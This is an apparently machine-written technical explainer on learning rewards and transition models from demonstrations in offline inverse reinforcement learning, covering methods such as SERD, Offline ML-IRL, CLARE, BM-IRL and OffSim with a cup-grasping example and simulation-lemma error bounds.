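# Imitation by learning a reward function and a transition model: how errors in each affect the policy

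## Learning from demonstrations: the problem and its terms

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of an expert performing it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to specify. The usual alternative, reinforcement learning, needs a numerical reward that scores the program's behaviour, and writing that reward by hand is often the hard part. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even inserting a peg using camera images requires a non-trivial reward.

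A learner can copy the expert's recorded actions, or it can infer a reward that would explain them and then search for behaviour that scores well on that reward. To search, it must find out what each action leads to, and if it cannot practise in the real world, it has to learn that from recordings too. The resulting behaviour then depends on both a learned reward and a learned model of the world, and either can be wrong.

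### The decision process

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup from a table. Such a task is usually described as a Markov decision process, which divides it into time steps. At each step, the state s includes the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, the opening of its gripper, and the position of the cup. The state must contain everything about the past that helps predict the future. The action a is the motor command for the next fraction of a second. The transition distribution P(s′|s,a) gives the probability of each next state s′. If the cup is dry and the grip is firm, one next state has nearly all the probability, but a wet cup can slip, so states in which it has slipped have some probability too. The reward R(s,a) is a number for each step, for example 1 while the cup is in the air and 0 otherwise.

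A sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and with γ = 0 only the present step's reward counts. Any γ below 1 keeps the return finite even in a task that never ends, if the rewards are bounded. Many tasks also have a horizon T, a fixed number of steps after which the episode stops. In tasks without one, 1/(1−γ) acts as an approximate horizon, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

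A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its quality is its expected return, which V(s) and Q(s,a) help to compute. The value V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from state s onwards, and Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

The last term is occupancy, which measures how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

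ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s under π)

The expected return is the sum of each state-action pair's occupancy times its reward, so two policies with the same occupancy earn the same return under every possible reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) builds on a related fact, that within one environment each occupancy belongs to exactly one policy. The same policy can have a different occupancy in another environment. For example, if a policy that lifts dry cups drops wet ones, its occupancy changes even though its rule for choosing actions has not.

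### Three routes from the same recordings

Suppose a person guides the arm through fifty successful pickups while a computer stores every state and action.

Behaviour cloning treats those records as a supervised learning problem, with the state as input and the expert's action as the correct answer. The engineer chooses a family of policies, often a neural network, and adjusts its parameters until its actions resemble the recorded ones. The method uses neither a reward nor a transition model. Its known weakness is compounding error. A small mistake can carry the arm into a state the expert never visited, where the next mistake is likely to be larger.

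Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or nearly so. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares this with cloning a policy, using the example of a car crossing a city. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction, while a learner that infers a reward may pick up a preference for fast roads with few stop signs, which still applies at junctions missing from the recordings. A reward can also suit a robot whose body differs from the expert's, for which the expert's exact movements would be wrong. But the learner must still work out which actions achieve a high reward. In the classic form of IRL, it does this by trying policies in the real environment, comparing the results with the demonstrations, correcting the reward and trying again. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse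 Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists this need for the target environment, or an accurate simulator of it, among the main obstacles to wider use.

The remaining route replaces the real environment with a learned one. The learner fits a transition model P̂ to recorded triples of state, action and next state, then tries out actions inside the model. The triples need not come from an expert. Clumsy attempts, random motion and recordings of other tasks also show how the arm and the cup behave, and they cover situations that a skilled person avoids. The danger is that optimisation exploits the model's mistakes. If P̂ wrongly predicts that a cup sticks to an open gripper, a planner will try to lift cups without closing the gripper.

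| Route | Demonstrations | Other recorded transitions | New trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Required | Not used | None |
| Inferred reward, real environment | Required | Not required | Many |
| Inferred reward, learned transition model | Required | Useful, often essential | None with fixed data; some if the learner may go back and correct its model |

### The soft-optimal policy

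Inferring a reward from behaviour takes an assumption about how the two are connected. Strict optimality is too brittle, since a single fumble in fifty recordings would rule out every sensible reward. Most current methods assume instead that the expert maximises return plus entropy. The entropy of a policy in a state is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is large when the policy spreads its probability over many actions and zero when it always picks the same one. The policy that maximises the sum is the soft-optimal policy, and it satisfies three equations:

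π(a|s) ∝ exp Q(s,a)

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)], with s′ drawn from P(·|s,a)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

Suppose that in some state the arm can grasp the cup by the handle, with Q = 2, or by the rim, with Q = 1. The soft-optimal policy takes the handle 73% of the time and the rim 27%. The value of the state, V, is log(e² + e¹), or about 2.31, which is higher than either Q because V includes the entropy bonus. An ordinary optimal policy would always take the handle, and the value would be 2.

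If the horizon is finite, a computer solves these equations backwards from the last step. If it is infinite, the computer applies them repeatedly until the values converge. This is ordinary value iteration with the maximum over actions replaced by a smooth approximation, the log-sum-exp. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) puts an adjustable weight β on the entropy, so that action probabilities depend on Q/β. The equations above use β = 1. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches one that is optimal without the entropy term.

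Every action now has nonzero probability, so no demonstration is impossible. Gleave and Toyer describe the entropy term as a way of modelling an expert's lapses as random mistakes. It does not account for systematic mistakes, so if the person grasps the rim out of habit, the method will almost certainly learn a reward for grasping rims.

The second equation contains both the reward and the transition distribution. An error in either one can therefore change Q, and through Q the policy's choice of action, even when the other is correct.

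### Two ways to fit the reward

Maximum-likelihood IRL searches for the reward parameters θ that make the recorded actions most probable. For each candidate θ, the learner computes the soft-optimal policy π_θ, adds up log π_θ(a|s) over the demonstrations (discounting later steps), and moves θ in the direction that raises the total. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as the height of the cup or the force of the grip, this direction is the expert's average discounted feature totals minus the learner's. For example, if the expert carries the cup higher than the learner does, the weight on height increases. The method takes a lot of computation because the learner must solve a new planning problem every time θ changes.

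Min-max IRL sets up a contest over the same quantities:

min over R, max over π: (return of π under R) − (return of the expert under R) + β · (entropy of π)

For a given reward, the inner maximisation finds the policy whose return exceeds the expert's by the most. The outer minimisation searches for the reward that makes this margin smallest. Adversarial imitation takes this form, training a policy against a reward that is repeatedly adjusted to distinguish the learner from the expert.

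Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the likelihood and min-max formulations agree when the expert's full distribution of trajectories is known. With a finite set of recordings, they still agree if transitions are deterministic. If transitions are random, the two differ because the recorded cups may have slipped more or less often than expected, which adds a term to the likelihood. This term makes the likelihood problem nonconvex in general, so a search can get stuck at a poor solution, whereas the min-max problem remains convex for reward classes such as weighted sums of features. Both formulations require the occupancy of the learner's own policy, which must come from the real environment, a simulator or P̂.

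### Origins

Cloning is the oldest of these methods. *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) traces it to Dean Pomerleau, who trained neural networks to steer a vehicle in work from 1989 and 1990. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave early algorithms for IRL in 2000 and encountered its central difficulty, which is that many different rewards make the expert's policy optimal. The most trivial is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

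In 2004, Abbeel and Ng showed how to imitate an expert without identifying the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and aimed only to match the expert's expected feature totals. A policy that does so earns the same return as the expert whatever the true weights are. Their algorithm picks the weights under which the expert beats all earlier policies by the widest margin, trains a new policy for those weights, and repeats until the margin is small.

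Many policies can match the same totals, however. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the trajectory distribution with the highest entropy, which makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its return. This works when transitions are deterministic. When they are random, the formula treats chance outcomes as though the agent could choose them, so a risky shortcut can look attractive because of a good but unlikely outcome. Ziebart's 2010 revision uses causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the choice of action given what has happened so far. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa et al., 2018) explains that this removes the bonus a policy would otherwise get for entering unpredictable parts of the environment. The soft-optimal policy above also comes from this revision. The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues gives the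 2008 form for random environments, where the causal version should be used instead.

Ho and Ermon then asked why one should solve for a reward at all when only a policy is needed. They showed that IRL with no restriction on the reward, followed by reinforcement learning, yields a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy, and they proposed matching occupancies directly. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's and trains the policy to make the classifier fail. It learns no transition model and needs new trials throughout training.

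### Why the reward need not be the expert's own

A learned reward can differ from the expert's at every state and still produce the same behaviour. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified the main reason, now known as potential shaping. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every transition, where Φ can be any function of the state, such as one that rises as the gripper nears the cup. In the discounted sum along a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀) (in a task with a finite horizon, Φ must be zero at the end). Every policy starting from s₀ therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. The soft-optimal policy does not change either, since Q(s,a) falls by Φ(s) for every action. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant also preserves the ordinary optimal policy,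 but not the soft-optimal one. For example, if the choice between handle and rim is the last step of the task, doubling the reward shifts the split from 73–27 to 88–12. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward can change which policy is optimal in some environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result to all changes that preserve optimal policies.

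### What can go wrong

Because of shaping, the numerical distance between a learned reward and the true one is a poor measure of error. The relevant measure is how much return the resulting policy loses, and this loss can have several causes.

One source of error is too little data. Fifty pickups are only a sample, so their averages differ from the expert's true averages. Ho and Ermon note that a learner that matched a small sample exactly would avoid every state-action pair missing from it, simply because those pairs were not recorded. The transition model can also lack data. It may have no example of a gripper striking the cup off-centre, and fifty more clean pickups are unlikely to provide one.

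Misspecification means that no member of the learner's class of rewards, models or policies is the true one, so some error remains however much data there is. For example, the features may leave out how full the cup is, although the expert lifts full cups more slowly, or the transition model may predict a single next state although the real cup sometimes slips. For IRL, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a problem well-specified when some reward in the class has a soft-optimal policy that reproduces the expert's distribution of trajectories. If the expert is a person with firm habits, there may be no such reward among those a designer would think to include.

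Incomplete optimisation occurs when the computation stops before reaching a better answer that exists within the class and that the data would support. Nested methods are prone to this because solving the planning problem fully after each adjustment of the reward usually takes too much computation. Wei and colleagues, for example, instead update the policy and the reward side by side, with the policy on a faster time scale. The reward is therefore updated using a policy that is not quite the soft-optimal one.

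More data reduces the first kind of error, more computation reduces the last, and only a better choice of class reduces misspecification. All of them can affect both the reward and the transition model. The final policy's return combines their effects, so the proofs give reward error and model error separate terms.

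## How a reward and a transition model are fitted to recorded data

In offline learning, the learner cannot run new trials, so it has to learn both the reward and the transition model from recordings. These often consist of the expert's demonstrations and a separate set of transitions, which can come from any source.

In the sticky-gripper example, the policy benefits from the model's mistakes, which the survey *World Models* (2026) calls model exploitation. In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, the data include the correct rewards, but here the learner infers the reward by comparing the expert's behaviour with its own inside the model. A model error can therefore distort the learned reward too. For example, the learner may keep the cup in the air longer in the model than the expert did in reality. The maximum-likelihood update then lowers the weight on height, even though that weight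 was correct.

The algorithms differ mainly in whether the expert's actions influence the transition model and in how they keep the policy away from states and actions where the model is inaccurate.

### The expert's actions as evidence about transitions

The usual way to fit a transition model is to look only at next states, for example by counting how often an object slipped after being grasped by the rim. Expert demonstrations are a poor source for such counts because experts avoid bad actions. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* that this avoidance also provides information. An expert who knows how the world behaves chooses actions for their outcomes, so the choices carry information about outcomes that never appear in the recordings.

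Suppose holding the cup is worth 3 and having dropped it is worth 0. A handle grasp never slips, a rim grasp slips with unknown probability p, and there is no other reward or discounting. Then Q is 3 for the handle and 3(1−p) for the rim. For a soft-optimal expert, the log of the ratio of the handle probability to the rim probability equals the difference in Q, which is 3p. If the expert takes the handle 73% of the time, that log is about 1, so p is about 1/3. The learner can estimate p this way even if the recordings contain no slips. But it must know the values 3 and 0, because a rim grasp that never slips but lowers the reward by 1 would produce the same choices.

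The method, SERD for short, has three sets of parameters: the reward weights θ_R, the expert's beliefs about transitions θ_B, and the real transitions θ_T. It maximises the log-probability of everything in the demonstrations:

L(θ) = Σ over demonstrations, Σₜ [ log π(aₜ|sₜ; θ_R, θ_B) + log P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ; θ_T) ]

A further term for the starting states does not depend on the parameters. The policy π is soft-optimal for the reward θ_R under the expert's believed transition model θ_B. If θ_R, θ_B and θ_T are separate, the second term fits θ_T to the recorded transitions, and the actions affect only θ_R and θ_B. If the designer assumes that the expert's beliefs are correct and sets θ_B = θ_T, the actions also become evidence about the real transitions, because both terms then depend on the same transition parameters. Herman and colleagues made this assumption in their experiments.

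To increase L, the learner needs the derivative of log π with respect to each parameter. Writing ∂ for that derivative, the soft-optimal equations give

∂ log π(a|s) = ∂Q(s,a) − Σₐ′ π(a′|s) ∂Q(s,a′)

A recorded action therefore moves a parameter in whichever direction raises that action's Q relative to the policy's average. The derivative of Q is

∂Q(s,a) = ∂R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ ∂P(s′|s,a) V(s′) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Σₐ′ π(a′|s′) ∂Q(s′,a′)

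where P is the transition distribution that the expert believes in. For a reward weight, the middle term is zero and ∂R is the feature itself, so ∂Q is the expected discounted total of that feature from (s,a) onwards. For a transition parameter, ∂R is zero. What matters is then the middle term: moving probability towards a next state changes Q in proportion to that state's value. The last term carries both effects back from later steps.

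In the cup example, the derivative of Q for the rim with respect to p is −3. At p = 0 the policy chooses the handle and the rim with equal probability, so each recorded handle grasp adds 1.5 to the gradient for p and each rim grasp subtracts 1.5. The data contain 73 handle grasps for every 27 rim grasps, so p rises. At p = 1/3 each handle grasp adds 0.81 and each rim grasp subtracts 2.19, and the totals over the 73 handle grasps and 27 rim grasps cancel.

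SERD starts from a simple estimate of the transitions from recorded next states. It then solves for the soft-optimal policy, solves the derivative equation, moves all the parameters one step, and repeats. The derivative equation is linear, so it can be solved directly, but the computation grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs. Herman and colleagues prove that a simple iteration also converges to the solution, but the computation for even one pass grows with the square. The algorithm has to list every state and action, which is possible for a small grid but not for an arm with continuous joint angles.

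*Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, by Benac, Sharma and colleagues, applies the same idea to the transition model alone. It uses the expert's near-optimality to constrain the model, so the narrow coverage of expert data becomes informative. One application is the treatment of low blood pressure in intensive care.

### Fitting the model first

In two-stage estimation, the expert's choices do not influence the transition model. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, Offline ML-IRL, where ML stands for maximum likelihood.

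The first stage uses the transition set. The learner trains an ensemble, which is a group of neural networks with the same task. Each network i predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next state, with mean μᵢ(s,a) and covariance Σᵢ(s,a), and training maximises the likelihood of the recorded next states. The learner then computes a penalty from the ensemble, for example

U(s,a) = − maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s,a)‖

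The double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is large wherever at least one network predicts a wide spread of possible next states. Another common penalty measures how much the networks' predictions differ. Both are forms of pessimism, because they make the learner treat actions with uncertain outcomes as worse than the model predicts.

Predicted spread and disagreement between networks can both differ from the model's actual error. Predicted spread is also large where the world is random, so a wet cup incurs a penalty even if the model has learned its slip probability exactly from thousands of recordings. Networks trained in similar ways can agree on a wrong prediction. Wei and colleagues consider these mismatches a weakness of the approach, because a penalty must be designed carefully to identify unfamiliar states and actions.

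In the second stage, P̂ and U stay fixed while the learner looks for a reward:

maximise over θ: E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) ]

where π_θ maximises E_P̂[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R_θ(sₜ,aₜ) + U(sₜ,aₜ) + entropy of π in sₜ ) ]

This is maximum-likelihood IRL with two changes to the planning problem. The transitions come from P̂, and the penalty is added to the reward. The algorithm actually climbs a slightly different function, which omits a term that is small if P̂ is accurate on the states and actions the expert visits. The gradient of that function is

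E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇R_θ(sₜ,aₜ) ] − E_P̂[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇R_θ(sₜ,aₜ) under π_θ ]

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is again the expert's feature totals minus the learner's, but the learner's totals now come from the transition model.

Instead of finding π_θ exactly for every θ, the algorithm alternates between short steps:

1. Estimate Q in the model for the current reward plus penalty, and set the new policy proportional to exp Q.
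2. Draw one expert trajectory from the recordings, and generate one trajectory by running the new policy in the model.
3. Add up the discounted reward gradients along each trajectory, subtract the learner's sum from the expert's, and move θ a small distance in that direction.

The reward must change slowly enough for the policy to adapt to it. In their experiments, Zeng and colleagues ran MOPO, an existing offline algorithm, for 20 simulated episodes between reward updates. They prove that the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√K over K rounds, apart from a remainder due to errors in estimating Q. The search therefore approaches a point where the gradient is zero. That point is the global optimum if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, but it may not be if the reward is a neural network, as in their experiments.

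The penalty also affects the learned reward. If the expert sometimes enters a region where the ensemble is uncertain, U penalizes copying the expert there, and R_θ has to rise to compensate. The learned reward therefore explains the expert's behavior in combination with this model and penalty, and it may suit another model less well.

### Pessimism inside the reward

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, also fit an ensemble first, but they make the reward itself pessimistic. Their concern is that a flexible reward function, fitted to a few expert states, can take high values elsewhere by accident. CLARE chooses the reward that minimises

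Z · E_model[R] − E_expert[R] − E_all[β(s,a) R(s,a)] + Z · ψ(R)

E_model averages over the state-action pairs that the current policy visits in the learned model, E_expert over the expert records, and E_all over the expert and other records together. The term ψ(R), which is R² in the experiments, discourages extreme rewards, and Z = 1 + E_all[β] balances the terms. Minimising this loss lowers the reward of pairs that the policy reaches in the model, raises the reward of the expert's pairs, and adjusts the reward of each recorded pair according to its weight β. When β = 0 everywhere, the method reduces to ordinary min-max IRL inside a learned model.

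The weights depend on the same largest-spread measure that appears in U and on a threshold u chosen by the user. If an expert record's spread is above u, the record gets a negative β that exactly cancels its ordinary weight. CLARE then distributes the freed weight evenly over all records below the threshold, whether or not they came from the expert.

For example, suppose there are 100 expert records and 900 others, with 20 of the expert records above the threshold and 500 records of both kinds below it. Each expert record starts with a weight of 0.01, so the 20 lose 0.2 in total. This is split equally among the 500, adding 0.0004 to each. The 420 non-expert records among the 500 end up with about 17% of the total weight.

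Yue and colleagues prove that the learner then seeks a policy whose occupancy in the model is close to this reweighted mixture. They derive the ideal weights from the true model error, which is unknown in practice, so they use the ensemble's spread instead. For the policy step, they use soft actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm for soft-optimal policies, and add a term that pulls the policy towards recorded actions. This term has no theoretical guarantee, but they found that it speeds up training.

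Zeng and colleagues object that matching such a mixture can make the learner imitate the wrong behaviour when there are few demonstrations and most transitions come from a poor policy. For example, if 90 of the 100 expert records were above the threshold and 500 records were still below it, the non-expert records would receive 88% of the weight. A low threshold reduces the risk of exploiting the model, but it can therefore increase the risk of copying clumsy attempts.

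### One objective for the reward and the model

Wei and colleagues return to simultaneous estimation and extend it to problems too large for SERD. They maximise the average, over recorded triples, of

log π(a|s) + λ log P̂(s′|s,a)

where π is the soft-optimal policy for the current reward in the current model P̂. The model affects both terms: it helps to determine the policy, and it predicts the next states. In their Bayesian interpretation, P̂ is the expert's internal model of the world, and λ expresses how accurate one believes that internal model to be. The second term acts as the prior, although it is an unusual prior because it depends on the recorded next states.

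Setting λ close to zero assumes that the expert may be badly mistaken about the world. Recorded next states then have almost no influence on the fit, and P̂ becomes whatever belief best explains the expert's actions. This is useful to a psychologist who wants to know why someone avoids handles, since the person may believe that handles break. But it is risky to plan with such a model, because the first term alone favours a P̂ in which the expert's actions lead to good states and other actions lead to bad ones, whether or not they really do.

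If λ is large, the designer is assuming that the expert knows the world well. P̂ must then fit the recorded transitions closely, and the expert's actions can influence only what the recordings leave open. Wei and colleagues show that, for a model that is accurate on the expert's data, the discounted sum of the first term is approximately

(return of the expert under R) − E[V(s₀)]

Here V(s₀) is the soft value that the best policy achieves in P̂. The expert's recorded return does not depend on the transition model, so fitting P̂ can improve the objective only by lowering V(s₀). If no recording shows a gripper striking a cup off-centre, P̂ can predict that the cup falls over, and any policy that relied on off-centre strikes loses its apparent advantage. In effect, the learner plans against the worst-case dynamics outside the data. This is another form of pessimism, but it comes from the model's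 predictions and needs no separate penalty.

Wei and colleagues describe SERD as roughly the case of a very small λ. Their description fits the version in which the expert's beliefs have separate parameters, because recorded next states do not affect those parameters. When θ_B = θ_T, as in the experiments of Herman and colleagues, the two logarithms have equal weight, which corresponds to λ = 1.

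Two algorithms fit the reward and the transition model P̂ to recorded data. Both begin each round by improving the policy with soft actor-critic, using recorded transitions and short rollouts (simulated trajectories) in P̂. They differ in how they update the reward and the model.

BM-IRL (Bayesian model-based IRL) compares the recorded actions with the learner's. It starts some rollouts with a recorded action and others with an action from the learner's policy, and it continues all of them under the learner's policy. The reward step raises the total reward after recorded actions and lowers it after the learner's. The model step then increases

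λ₁ · [ EV after recorded actions − EV after the learner's actions ] + λ₂ · log P̂(s′|s,a)

where EV(s,a) is the expected value of the next state under P̂, added up along the rollout with discounting. The ratio λ₂/λ₁ plays the role of λ.

RM-IRL (robust model-based IRL) is a cheaper version for large λ. Its reward step compares recorded expert trajectories directly with the learner's rollouts. Its model step leaves out the part about recorded actions and increases

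− λ₁ · EV after the learner's actions + λ₂ · log P̂(s′|s,a)

In this step, the learner samples next states from P̂ and checks whether each is better or worse than expected. It then makes the better ones less likely and the worse ones more likely, while the second term keeps the model close to the recorded transitions.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ still need tuning, although Wei and colleagues present the absence of a hand-designed penalty as an advantage. In their experiments on simulated robots, they set λ₁ to 0.01 and λ₂ to 1, and found that a small λ₁ led to severe model exploitation. If λ₁ were too large, the model could contradict the recordings. BM-IRL is also less stable in training than RM-IRL, and its performance can alternate between near-optimal and mediocre.

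### Newer variants

Ahn, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *OffSim*, change which two parts compete. In min-max IRL, the reward distinguishes the expert from the learner's policy. In OffSim, it distinguishes recorded next states from predicted ones:

min over R, max over P̂: α · (entropy of P̂) + E_predicted[R(s,s′)] − E_recorded[R(s,s′)] + ψ(R)

Both averages start from the expert's recorded states and actions. One uses next states drawn from P̂, and the other uses the recorded next states. This stage uses no policy. The policy is trained afterwards in rollouts of only five steps, with the reward and model fixed.

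OffSim uses an entropy term to encourage the model to spread its predictions, and it has no uncertainty penalty. Ahn and colleagues argue that spreading the predictions prevents overfitting and leads to broader exploration during policy training. Offline ML-IRL does almost the reverse, since it penalizes widely spread predictions.

For a fixed reward, the transition model that maximises the objective is P̂(s′|s,a) ∝ exp(R(s,s′)/α), which does not depend on the action. A fully optimised model would therefore predict the same outcome for an open gripper as for a closed one. Training may stop well before that point, but the published objective does not rule it out, because it has no separate term for fitting recorded next states. Policy training also includes a term that pulls the policy towards the expert's recorded actions, so good performance alone does not show that the reward and the model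 are good.

OffSim+ extends OffSim by adding lower-quality data and requiring the average reward on expert data to exceed the average on the other data by a chosen margin. The reward then reflects a direct comparison between better and worse behaviour, which OffSim lacks.

*BiCQL-ML* (2025) removes the transition model used in Offline ML-IRL, on the grounds that the model and policy evaluation add complexity and computation. It combines maximum-likelihood reward fitting with conservative Q-learning, which keeps Q low for actions that the data do not support. Reward learning requires no rollouts and no separate policy. Model error is no longer a separate quantity, but missing data is still a problem because Q must cover unrecorded actions.

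| Method | Recorded data | What stays fixed while the reward changes | Protection against model exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERD | Expert demonstrations | Neither reward nor model | No specific protection |
| Offline ML-IRL | Demonstrations and a transition set | Model and penalty U | Penalty for uncertain states and actions |
| CLARE | Demonstrations, usually with lower-quality data | Model and weights β | Lower reward for pairs reached in the model; less weight on uncertain records |
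| BM-IRL, RM-IRL | Demonstrations and a transition set | Neither reward nor model | Worst-case predictions outside the data, if λ is large |
| OffSim | Demonstrations; OffSim+ adds lower-quality data | Neither, until policy training begins | Short rollouts and a pull towards recorded actions |
| BiCQL-ML | A fixed dataset | No transition model | Not applicable; low Q for unsupported actions |

### Whether to fit them separately or together

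Zeng and colleagues favour fitting in two stages because the design is modular. Keeping the real and learned dynamics in separate parts of the objective makes the reward search tractable. In a later thesis, *Aligning Human and AI Systems*, Zeng (2025) describes the learned model as an additional virtual environment that the agent can interact with. An engineer can test the model on held-out transitions before choosing any reward, and replace it when a better kind of model appears. *World Models* describes one candidate, the Diffusion World Model, which predicts several future steps together instead of one at a time.

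The argument for estimating the reward and the transition model simultaneously is that fixing the model beforehand leaves some evidence unused. Herman and colleagues note that a wrong transition model distorts the reward inferred from it, and that the expert's choices could help to correct both. Simultaneous estimation matters most when there are few demonstrations and no other transition data. Wei and colleagues add that the two-stage design, which fits the transition model first and then holds it fixed, depends heavily on that model's accuracy. A model can also predict well on average but be poor for choosing actions, a problem that *World Models* notes in offline learning generally.

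The disagreement is about how far the expert's choices can be trusted as evidence about the world. They are good evidence if the expert knows what each action leads to and acts accordingly. But if a person grasps the rim out of habit, SERD with θ_B = θ_T may wrongly infer that handles slip. A two-stage method cannot make this mistake, because its transition model learns only from next states. A large λ limits the mistake to situations that the recordings do not cover, where a two-stage method would have to rely on its penalty.

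## Proofs: how much return a reward error and a model error can cost

A policy trained in a learned model earns a different return in that model than in the real world. The proofs below bound this difference, and then how far the learner's return can fall below the expert's.

### One policy in two worlds

A fixed policy π, such as one way of picking up the cup, has a predicted return under the learned reward R̂ and learned transition model P̂, and a true return under the true reward R and real transitions P. One number measures the reward error and another the model error, both averaged over π's occupancy in the real world.

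- ε_r is the average absolute difference between R and R̂.
- ε_P is the average total variation distance between P and P̂, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the cup slips 3% of the time and the model predicts 2%, the distance is 0.01.

All rewards, true and learned, lie between −R_max and R_max.

The proof starts from the predicted return and corrects one transition at a time. Let V̂(s) be the value of π from state s under R̂ and P̂. Let Gₖ be the expected return when the first k transitions follow P and the rest follow P̂, with R̂ as the reward throughout. G₀ is then the predicted return, and as k grows, Gₖ approaches the return that π would earn in the real world under R̂. Only one transition differs between Gₖ and Gₖ₊₁, so

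Gₖ₊₁ − Gₖ = γᵏ⁺¹ · E[ E_P V̂(s′) − E_P̂ V̂(s′) ]

where the outer average is over the states and actions that π reaches after k real transitions. V̂ lies between −R_max/(1−γ) and R_max/(1−γ). The difference inside the brackets is therefore at most 2R_max/(1−γ) times the total variation distance at that state and action. Adding up the differences for every k cancels all the intermediate terms, and the total is at most 2γR_max ε_P/(1−γ)².

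The last correction replaces R̂ with R. It changes each step by that step's reward error, and the discount weights of all the steps add up to 1/(1−γ). Together,

|true return − predicted return| ≤ ε_r/(1−γ) + 2γR_max ε_P/(1−γ)²

This is a form of the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. The model term has an extra factor of 1/(1−γ) because a wrong transition also affects later steps. A reward error at step 10 changes only that step's score, but if the model fails to predict a slip at step 10, every later predicted reward is wrong too, since the real cup is on the floor and the predicted one is still in the air.

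If R_max = 1 and both errors are 0.01, then at γ = 0.9 the reward term is 0.1 and the model term is 1.8. The maximum return is 10, so the bound is useful. At γ = 0.99 the terms are 1 and 198, and the maximum return is 100. Returns between −100 and 100 can't differ by more than 200, so the model term gives almost no information.

### How much of this is slack in the proof

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, assume rewards between 0 and 1, which halves the model term. At γ = 0.99 the model term is then 99, and the reward term brings the total to 100, still the whole range of possible returns. Part of the problem is that the classic proof counts another 1% of the probability as misplaced at every step, so after 150 steps it has counted 150%, although at most 100% can be misplaced.

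Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the real and predicted state distributions still share. After t steps they share at least (1 − ε_P)ᵗ, which is about 37% after 100 steps at ε_P = 0.01. The resulting limit is

1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_r)/(1−γ(1−ε_P))

where ε_r and ε_P are now the largest errors in any state, not averages. With both errors at 0.01, it is about 0.92 at γ = 0.9, where the classic limit for the same rewards is 1.0. At γ = 0.99 it is about 50.

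Lobel and Parr also construct a case that reaches this bound, so no proof from the same assumptions can give a tighter one. In the cup example, suppose the arm actually holds the cup forever and earns 1 per step, for a return of 100. If the model predicts a 1% chance at each step that the cup drops for good, the predicted return is about 50. A transition error of 1% can therefore change the prediction by half the maximum return, even if the reward is exactly right.

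### Comparing the two error terms

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from the lemma that reward error is not severe compared with model error. This is true when the two errors are numerically equal, but they have different units. A reward inferred from fifty recordings could easily be off by half of R_max in many states, while a model trained on millions of transitions might be off by 0.001. At γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the reward term would then be 5 and the model term 0.18.

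ε_r can also be large when the reward error does no harm, because of potential shaping. Suppose again that the choice between handle and rim is the last step of the task, with true rewards of 2 and 1, and that the soft-optimal expert chooses them 73% and 27% of the time. One could use the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.31 and −1.31, as a learned reward. Each differs from the true reward by 2.31, yet the handle is still better by exactly 1.

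*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) uses this substitution in a proof. The log-probability of a soft-optimal expert's action is a shaped version of the true reward. The proof measures reward error by how much the learned reward changes the difference in return between expert and learner. This measure is zero in the cup example, although ε_r is 2.31.

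### What changes when the learner plans in the model

So far the policy was fixed before anyone looked at the model. A planner searches for whichever policy the model rates highest. Write J(π) for a policy's true return and Ĵ(π) for its predicted return, and let π̂ be the best policy in the model and π* the best in the real world. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

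The middle bracket cannot be positive, since π̂ has the highest predicted return. Each of the other two is the gap between true and predicted return for a single policy, so the simulation lemma applies twice, once on the states that π* visits and once on those that π̂ visits. If the errors are the same as before for both policies, the bound doubles from 1.9 to 3.8 at γ = 0.9.

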